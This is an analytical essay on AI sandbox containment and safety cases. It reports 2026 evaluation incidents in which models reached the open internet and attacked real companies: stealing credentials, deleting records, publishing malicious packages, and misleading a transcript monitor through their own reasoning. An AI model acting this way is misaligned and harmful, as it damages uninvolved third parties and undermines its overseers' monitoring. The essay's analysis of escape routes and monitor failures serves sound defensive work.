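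Barriers that depend on tedium are probably among the first to fail. None of the answer key was secret, so anyone willing to take the trouble could piece it together. Something similar happened in April, when AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of a timeline of AISI's research.

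### What skilled people could already do

flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that Opus 4.6 didn't crack anything. That is right, and a similar complaint applies to much of the other evidence. A competent programmer could have decrypted the answers, and every task in SandboxEscapeBench has a solution that people already knew. If these flaws were always open to a skilled person, perhaps the models have shown nothing new.

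They have shown little new about the flaws. But whether containment is adequate also depends on who will be inside, how many of them there will be and how long they will keep trying to get out. A human attacker usually has to break into a system before running any code on it, while an agent can run code from the start because its job requires it. Few companies would let a hostile professional run commands on their servers with only an ordinary container to hold them, yet many give an agent that access. An agent can also make repeated attempts at little expense, and a developer may run a thousand copies at once.

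The objection does show that the original standard matters. A barrier that can contain the malicious user Anderson's panel had in mind doesn't become inadequate when models reach the level of an average programmer, because its designers planned for much better programmers. It needs to be reassessed when models surpass the best human attackers, or when they can work in larger numbers than any group of human attackers could. Judgements that relied on the model being incompetent become outdated soonest.

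### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

Stronger models help defenders too. Opus 4.6 found the Firefox flaws while Anthropic was working with Mozilla, the browser's developer, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148 before Anthropic turned them into a test. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available. Such repairs raise c(B) in the inequality, and if they happen fast enough, a barrier may get stronger relative to the models inside it.

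This is a good reason to think that containment can keep up, but the original judgement can still go out of date. Somebody has to repeat the search with each new model, and the repairs have to reach every machine. Careful configuration or an update would fix many of the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, yet these weaknesses still turn up in real systems.

A developer also has to run a new model before knowing what it can do, so the first sandbox is one that people judged adequate for older models. The developer can reduce this risk by leaving a wide margin, for instance by keeping the first tests offline and starting with small token limits. That makes the early results less informative, since a model with few tokens and no internet access may fail at things it could otherwise do. AISI kept its internet access open for this reason.

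Better tools for finding flaws would not have caught AISI's mistake either. On 7 July 2026, three weeks before the incident, the institute described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. But AISI had chosen the open internet connection, so it wasn't a misconfiguration.

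## Configuration errors and faults between components

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In other evaluations in 2026, an internet connection was left open by mistake, so the models could attack real organisations without first breaking out of containment.

An integration fault occurs when each part of a system meets its own specification but the assembled system lacks a property that people attribute to it. Suppose a firewall blocks internet traffic from addresses 1 to 200 on a company's network, and another program gives each new sandbox the next free address. The 201st sandbox gets address 201, which the firewall doesn't block, so that sandbox can reach the internet even though the firewall and the program both work as specified.

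The engineers in this example were relying on an implication:

(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) ⇒ P

Two components can both meet their specifications without guaranteeing that no sandbox can reach the internet. That guarantee also requires every sandbox's address to be on the firewall's list, and neither specification includes this requirement.

A configuration error is simpler than a fault between components, because a setting differs from what the design calls for. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since people sometimes discover only afterwards that they had different designs in mind.

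### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic uses outside partners for some of its cybersecurity tests, including Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several AI developers. In Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, a model attacks a fictional company to retrieve a flag. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were in fact connected to the internet.

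On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, which did require unknown flaws. Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

The most harmful incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In a September report, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

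Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and Mythos 5 used them to reach the firm's live database. The scanner was meant to handle dangerous packages, so this was a second containment failure, at a company outside the test.

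The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application with basic techniques, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the activity.

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said that neither company had known about it. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. According to this source, the evaluations typically had internet access, and each side had its own expectations of how they would run. If so, Irregular may have supplied roughly the environment it thought its customers wanted,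 while Anthropic wrote a prompt that accurately described a different one, which would be an integration fault. But Irregular says the access was unintentional, which sounds more like a configuration error. The public accounts don't establish which it was.

### The incident that the first search missed

In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and then broke into third parties' systems. Irregular had also built this evaluation, and the prompt again said that there was no internet access.

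The July review missed it because Anthropic, in order to publish quickly, had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and the search did not find a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic searched the 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have got online. It was looking for the effects of a mistaken belief about which environments were connected, but it chose those runs using an incomplete belief about the same thing.

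Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This method was better because it started from what the transcripts contained, not from how someone thought the environments were set up. But the second stage still depended on a model's judgement, and Anthropic's own experiments show how such a judgement can go wrong.

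### What the models believed

In July Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had said.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test this, researchers showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, for about 1% of its actions.

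In another experiment, the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and edited the evidence it saw. When they added strong signs of a real network, the model said the target might be real in 88% of cases, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

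The other models reasoned differently. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. The research model at first decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. It eventually stopped, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran parts of that transcript, so the good outcome may have been luck.

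Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. A truthful prompt might therefore not have been enough to prevent the attacks.

The false belief also affected a safeguard that looks separate from the sandbox. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which uses a Claude model to review transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The error in the prompt may well have weakened both the model's own caution and the monitor, though a diagram would show all three as separate layers of protection.

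### One supplier and four developers

On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving its models. According to OpenAI, the prompt said there was no internet access, but the connection was open, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model attacked the real website through what seems to have been a basic weakness, and found and used credentials for it.

On 5 August, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The news site The Information had reported earlier that day that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the company's internal systems. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

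Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May during a test. Irregular ran this test too, and it again involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Sabin reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real.

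One supplier, Irregular, provided the environment behind all four disclosures, which came within two months. They are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence that developers can't seal a sandbox, even though the four developers compete, train their models separately and have their own security staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. It is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A fifth customer would also have been exposed, without any new mistake by Irregular.

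However, the developers' failures were partly independent, because any of them could have tested the connection. There is no sign that anyone did so effectively between January, when the earliest known incident occurred, and July.

Sharing a supplier made the response faster. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it had told all the relevant developers by the end of the month. If each developer had built its own faulty environment, one company's discovery would have given the others a reason to search for faults without showing them where to look.

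Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from August, traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

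Woodward seems to be right. Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which is a further reason to doubt Irregular's version. The clash of names explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a particular company, but it is unrelated to the package that Mythos 5 published. The open connection is the only fault common to both. Renaming the fictional company would have protected the owner of one website but left PyPI exposed.

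### Bugs around software with proofs

If vague specifications cause integration faults, stricter ones might help prevent them. The strictest method available is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and two studies have looked for bugs in software with such proofs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random programs that each have only one correct result under the rules of the language. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes compiled a valid program incorrectly without warning.

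One of these compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers found errors in CompCert too, but in parts the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which first reads the program and had not been proved correct at the time. Others came from the formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. CompCert's developers had left the limit out because they assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject anything too large. It did, so compilation failed instead of producing a faulty program.

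The proven part of CompCert held up very well in testing. By early 2011, Csmith had tested the development version for about six years of processor time without finding a program that CompCert translated wrongly. It found such programs for every other compiler in the study.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with correctness proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all of which run on several computers at once. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it.

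| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the operating system, the network or storage | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools that check the proof | 2 |
| The protocols covered by the proof | 0 |

Some of these bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results. In one system, the proved code relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but the connecting code used a standard network protocol that allows duplicates. Another system's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once, so a program that applied a request twice could still have passed. One bug in the tools could make them report success when the proof checker had crashed.

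Sixteen bugs in three prototypes is too small a sample for the table to show how faults are generally distributed in such software. But both studies found no errors in what the proofs covered and several where proved code interacted with something else. A proof makes the specification of one component reliable. The implication at the start of this section would still be faulty if S₁ to Sₙ had all been proved, because none of them includes the missing fact.

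Fonseca and colleagues used this pattern to decide where to test. Their toolkit focuses on the assumptions at the edges of the proved code and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Whether ordinary care would have been enough

An open internet connection can be explained as a simple configuration error. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, called that summer's incidents "preventable security mistakes". The Irregular cases strongly support this view, since a single attempt to load a public web page from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the problem. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was more critical, telling The Record that preventing them was "essentially the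 job they're supposed to be performing".

Configurations change constantly, and nobody checks the whole setup. Irregular says that testing a model before release involves at least thousands of simulations, often with different settings, and that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish. Even a correct check can go out of date. A company can confirm that a fictional name belongs to nobody, but someone may register it the following month.

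Woodward is sceptical of that last example. Irregular described the name clash as a human oversight, said the real domain was little known, and noted that new domains keep appearing. Rechecking names before each run would directly address only the last of these three explanations.

The general point survives the weak example. Ten components have 45 possible pairs, and each pair may depend on an assumption that neither component's owner has written down. Suppose engineers change something in an environment once a week, and each change has a 1% chance of opening a route to the internet. The chance that at least one change does so within a year is

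1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

The 1% error rate per change is hypothetical, but an engineer who achieved it would be doing well. Even then, the environment would have a fair chance of being open by the end of the year.

There is also some evidence that such errors are common among organisations that take security seriously. When Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a review of the company's internal evaluations, it reported various sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. METR (2026) reported that attackers had tried to get at its internal data in May through an access point it had exposed by mistake. They failed. (METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.)

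Both sides are right about different things. Each mistake was ordinary and somebody could have prevented it. But telling people to be careful won't necessarily prevent the next one, because care with one component doesn't reveal what the components do together. Testing the assembled system often enough to keep up with the changes is also an ordinary precaution, and it was missing. Robert Costello of Merlin Group, also speaking to Axios, expected the leading AI companies to be designing systems "that assume human error", which is a fair standard.

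### Testing the boundary in place

Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who checked 1,000 random transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any incidents, and would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

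A test of the connection itself doesn't have to wait for a model to misbehave. If the route is open, the first attempt to use it will succeed. A simple version could work like this:

1. Build the environment exactly as the evaluation will use it, with the same settings, accounts and supporting services.
2. From inside the sandbox, have ordinary software try every known route out. This includes direct connections, name lookups, the package mirror, other sandboxes, and any service that might pass a request on.
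3. Compare the results with a written list of the connections that the evaluation needs.
4. Refuse to start if anything else gets through, and repeat the test after every change.

Step 1 matters because testing a copy shows only that the copy is sealed. Repetition matters too, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to change a firewall rule during a run.

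A successful connection proves that the boundary is open, but a failed one shows only that a particular route was closed at that moment. The software will also miss any route its developers didn't think of. Because of these limits, Anthropic now asks outside partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses too. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People have to supervise this closely, and the test should run without internet access, preferably inside a second sandbox.

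These precautions are sensible, but they involve deliberately taking the test environment offline, so the model's escape attempt can't show whether the real environment is offline. The plain connection test is still necessary. Anthropic's rules require both, and partners must verify before every evaluation that the sandbox can contact only the service that runs the model.

Two of the other new rules address what went wrong inside the environment. Partners should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

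An instruction still provides only behavioural assurance, and its effect can fade quickly. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder about scope into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

Some evaluations need internet access. Irregular argues that a test can lose realism without it, because real attackers use the internet. The developer then can't seal the environment and has to depend on noticing when a model goes too far. Irregular points out that this is hard in a cybersecurity test, because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. Detection is much easier when the environment is supposed to be offline. Apart from the connection to the model, no traffic should go to a public address, so ordinary software can stop the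 run at the first attempt to reach one, without judging what the model was trying to do.

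## What a safety case can claim from structure

A developer who has tested a boundary may still have to convince a board, a customer or a regulator that the whole system is safe enough to run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and engineers now also write them for aircraft and self-driving cars.

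*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases could work for the most capable general-purpose models. Each case needs an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. The objective defines "safe enough". One sample objective requires the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to stay below one in ten million per year. The scope states which system, setting and period the case covers. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

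*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for building a safety case. The developer first describes the whole system, including its people and ordinary software, and lists the outcomes it must not cause. The developer then states the assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights. Finally, the developer divides the system into parts and assesses what each part could do alone, then what the parts could do together.

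A safety case often includes structural guarantees in its assumptions about the setting, so a mistake in one can undermine everything that follows. The last step of the case is the place to catch integration faults.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The main claim sits at the top of a diagram, and arguments connect it to narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to check. For example, substitution might replace "the model is bad at finding software flaws" with "the model failed this set of flaw-finding tasks".

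Each step needs a side-claim, which states why the step is justified. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims cover the time needed for monitoring, revising the safety case and the emergency shutdown. Even if the three times add up to seven days, the main claim follows only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Writing this assumption down as a side-claim lets a reviewer question it, for example by asking whether a weekend would delay the next activity.

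Evidence counts for more when it differs from what the developer already has. For a claim C and two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂,

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence in the claim. Suppose a connection test leaves an engineer 90% sure that a sandbox is sealed. Repeating the test an hour later would give the same result even if the sandbox had an opening that the test doesn't cover. Both probabilities on the right are therefore close to 1, and the engineer should still be 90% sure.

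Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a sandbox is sealed, and an outside team then attacks it and fails. If the team would always fail against a sealed sandbox but would get out of an open one half the time, the probability that the team would fail was 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. The evaluator's confidence that the sandbox is sealed rises to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 95%.

### Recording the doubts

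A defeater is a reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which are easy to illustrate with the claim that a sandbox has no route to the internet:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the sandbox contacting a public website.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The engineers may have run the connection test on a copy of the sandbox with different settings.
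- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The test may have been sound but tried only direct connections, while the claim also covers indirect ones.

Developers record each doubt about the argument, called a defeater, in the diagram next to the part it concerns. They can then try to resolve it by adding evidence, changing the system, or narrowing the claim. If none of these works, the doubt remains as a residual risk, and someone with the appropriate authority has to assess it and decide whether to accept it. Until then the argument is incomplete, however much evidence supports its other branches.

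Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to express confidence in a fragment of a safety case as a single number. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, and a full case has many more than seven. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of such calculations and one had a positive view. Such numbers are probably most useful for deciding which doubt to work on next.

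### Inability arguments and when they should lapse

The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm, even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues set out the premises of such an inability argument:

1. A red team, whose members play the attacker, has identified the ways in which a user or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the real thing, and a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful plans.
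3. The model fails these tasks even after extra training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out any ability the model has.
5. The model will stay unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, the period the case covers.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful plans as the users and the model are.

Goemans and colleagues apply this pattern to cyberattacks. In one of their scenarios, a model helps a technical non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They start with the least demanding scenarios because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

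Premise 4 is hard to establish, since a model may fail because someone trained or prompted it badly, or because it is hiding its ability. Premise 5 is the most likely to stop holding over time. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which developers can measure by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous tasks. A model that fails even the easy versions is probably far from being able to do the dangerous ones.

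Buhl and colleagues include an expiry rule in their sample case. The case leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for a stated amount of further training. Once the system exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new case. They also suggest reviewing the case at fixed intervals and after events such as the discovery of a new way around the model's safeguards.

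Google DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why such rules are necessary. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both a top human's skill at acting unnoticed and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the underlying abilities also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to increase them. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

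An inability argument should therefore lapse when the model gets further training or new tools, when it passes a task it was assumed to fail when the margin was set, or when the argument reaches its expiry date. It should also lapse if anyone finds that the model underperformed on purpose. Clymer and colleagues expected these arguments to scale poorly, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The leading models can already carry out cyberattacks, since several of them broke into real companies in 2026.

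Structural guarantees contain smaller inability arguments, such as the assumption that nothing behind a firewall will find a flaw in it. These assumptions should have expiry dates too.

### "The agent cannot reach the internet"

A safety case could include the claim "the agent cannot access the internet," but nobody could check it without knowing which agent is meant, how long the claim applies, and whether reaching the internet through another service counts.

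Consider a hypothetical company that tests an agent on programming tasks. The agent works in a virtual machine that can contact only two services, a store of software packages and the service that runs the model. The company could rewrite the sentence like this:

> Between 1 and 31 March 2027, in up to 1,000 runs of programming test T with model M, nothing the agent outputs can cause data to pass between the sandbox and the public internet, directly or through another service.

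The claim doesn't cover employees who knowingly publish the results. It also doesn't cover damage by the agent to the company's internal systems, which would need a separate claim. The claim rests on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Events that force a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The firewall blocks all traffic from the sandbox except to the two services | Connection test from inside the sandbox before every run | Network engineer | Any change to the firewall or to network addresses |
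| 2. The package store cannot pass requests on | It holds fixed copies, a separate firewall blocks its outgoing traffic, and engineers test this from the store | Package engineer | A software update or a new connection |
| 3. The model service fetches nothing for the agent | Review of its functions, and test requests containing a web address that the company monitors | Head of model operations | A new feature, such as web search |
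| 4. The agent cannot take control of the firewalls, the services or the machine beneath its sandbox | Up-to-date software and 600 failed escape attempts by the same model | Head of security | A new model, a higher token limit, more runs or a newly published flaw |
| 5. The sandbox contains no credentials for other systems | Scan of its files and settings before every run | Test engineer | New task files or software |
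| 6. No program that handles the agent's output opens web addresses in it | Trial transcripts containing the monitored address | Test manager | A new log viewer or scoring program |
| 7. The running system matches this description | Automatic comparison at the start of every run | Test manager | Any mismatch |

The claim also depends on these seven assumptions covering every route out. No test can fully establish this, so the company should ask people who didn't design the system to look for an eighth. If the log viewer automatically loads images from addresses in a transcript, the agent can send data out by writing an address that contains it. The sixth assumption rules this out, but a list like this could easily omit it because a log viewer seems unrelated to the sandbox.

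Each row has an owner because somebody has to notice when its evidence goes out of date. One person should also own the whole claim and have the power to stop the runs, since the row owners may each be right about their own component while the claim is false. If any of the listed events happens, the claim lapses and no run starts until someone reviews it. Otherwise a busy team could keep relying on an old claim because nobody had found time to review it.

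OpenAI's July sandbox would have failed at the second row, because its package server could pass requests on.

The owner also has to understand the claim. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. For the sandbox, a manager might have to predict what would happen if the package store began downloading missing packages. The researchers designed such tests but had not yet tried them on anyone.

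### What 600 failed attempts show

The evidence for the fourth assumption includes 600 escape attempts, none of which succeeded. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.005

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.5% per attempt. At a rate of 0.5%, the planned 1,000 runs would produce about five escapes if the agent made one attempt in each. To show with the same confidence that the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs was below 0.7%, the company would need more than 400,000 attempts without a success.

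The bound also covers only attacks like those tested. Suppose the 600 attempts were 30 methods tried 20 times each, and each method either always works or never does. The company has only 30 independent results. If the methods were a fair sample of those an agent might use, up to about 9.5% of such methods could work. The bound doesn't apply if the next model uses a kind of method that the sample didn't represent.

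The first assumption needs far fewer tests, because a firewall with fixed settings treats the same connection the same way every time.

Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such a failure to support Buhl and colleagues' sample objective of one in ten million per year by observation. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability such software needed.

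### Three safeguards and a shared cause

If no single safeguard can be shown to be good enough, the obvious remedy is to use several. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator password. The common cause occurs with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and have a probability of 0.009 for each safeguard. The chance that all three fail is then about

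0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The chance that all three safeguards fail together is one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the first figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the common cause, so adding safeguards that share it hardly helps. With two safeguards, the chance would be about one in 925, and the third lowers it only to about one in 999. Halving the share of common-cause failures would halve the risk.

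The figure of a tenth is only an example, but Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, give good reason to doubt independence. They tested a method in which separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

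*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more separately written versions of a program failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, although each version was very reliable. Copying could not explain this, because the programmers had worked separately. But they had worked from the same specification, and some inputs were probably harder than others for everyone.

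Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers objected that some critics had misdescribed their work. The experiment shows that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, although one experiment with one program can't show how strongly failures will be linked elsewhere. Butler and Finelli likewise held that independence could not be treated as an axiom.

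AI developers have more in common than those programmers did. They use many of the same software packages and cloud services, and in 2026 four of them relied on one supplier of test environments. A safety case that multiplies its safeguards' failure rates should list what those safeguards share, including suppliers, administrators and assumptions. If an agent and the model monitoring it share a false assumption about the sandbox, the monitor's approval adds little evidence of safety.

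OpenAI similarly concluded in its technical report on the July intrusion that no control should count as fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. Its earlier controls did not meet that standard because the package mirror, the shared credential and the outbound rules all depended on the same server.

OpenAI also concluded that establishing a guarantee once "is not enough". It wants AI agents to test the most important guarantees continually, but these agents may share a blind spot with the engineers or with the models that monitor the system. Simple connection tests and outside attackers would make the evidence more varied.

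### A case that assumed its conclusion

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. But the people who prepared this one assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

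Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for such exercises and warn that safety cases for AI could go the same way. They object that much of the work on these cases starts after a model is finished and relies on tests that found nothing wrong to show that it is safe. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to identify hazards before training and to keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system.

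The criticism is a little hard on Buhl and colleagues, who also recommend starting the case during development, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. But it does show a strength of structural guarantees. A decision to leave a payment system unconnected is the kind of design evidence safety engineers expect, and it doesn't depend on a test finding no problems. The danger is that people will start to treat "the sandbox has never leaked" as proof that it can't leak, just as they took 30 years of flights as proof that the Nimrod was safe.

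One defence is to have outsiders try to refute the safety case. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case spent about four person-months trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They challenged the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change with enough access got past ordinary checks without anyone hiding anything.

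The reviewers also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the measured abilities, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case, which made the review possible. It was unclear whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, so the company may never have intended to include some of the missing material.

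### Whether proofs can carry the case

Since testing can't establish very low failure rates, some researchers want to replace much of it with mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Goemans and colleagues describe the aim as "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", so a proof might show only that the chance of harm is below a stated limit.

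In the notation used for structural guarantees, the world model supplies the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the specification is P, and the verifier proves that P follows from the assumptions. For the sandbox, the world model could be a map of every machine and permitted connection. A program could then prove that no path on the map leads from the sandbox to the internet. Unlike a test, the proof would cover every path on the map, including ones no engineer had thought of.

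Sceptics doubt that proofs about a model of the world hold in the world itself. A proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as a log viewer that nobody included. The bugs around proved compilers and distributed systems were of this kind. The difficulty is much greater for a specification such as "no person comes to harm", because the model would have to predict how people respond to what an AI system writes, and nobody has a model of people accurate enough to support a proof.

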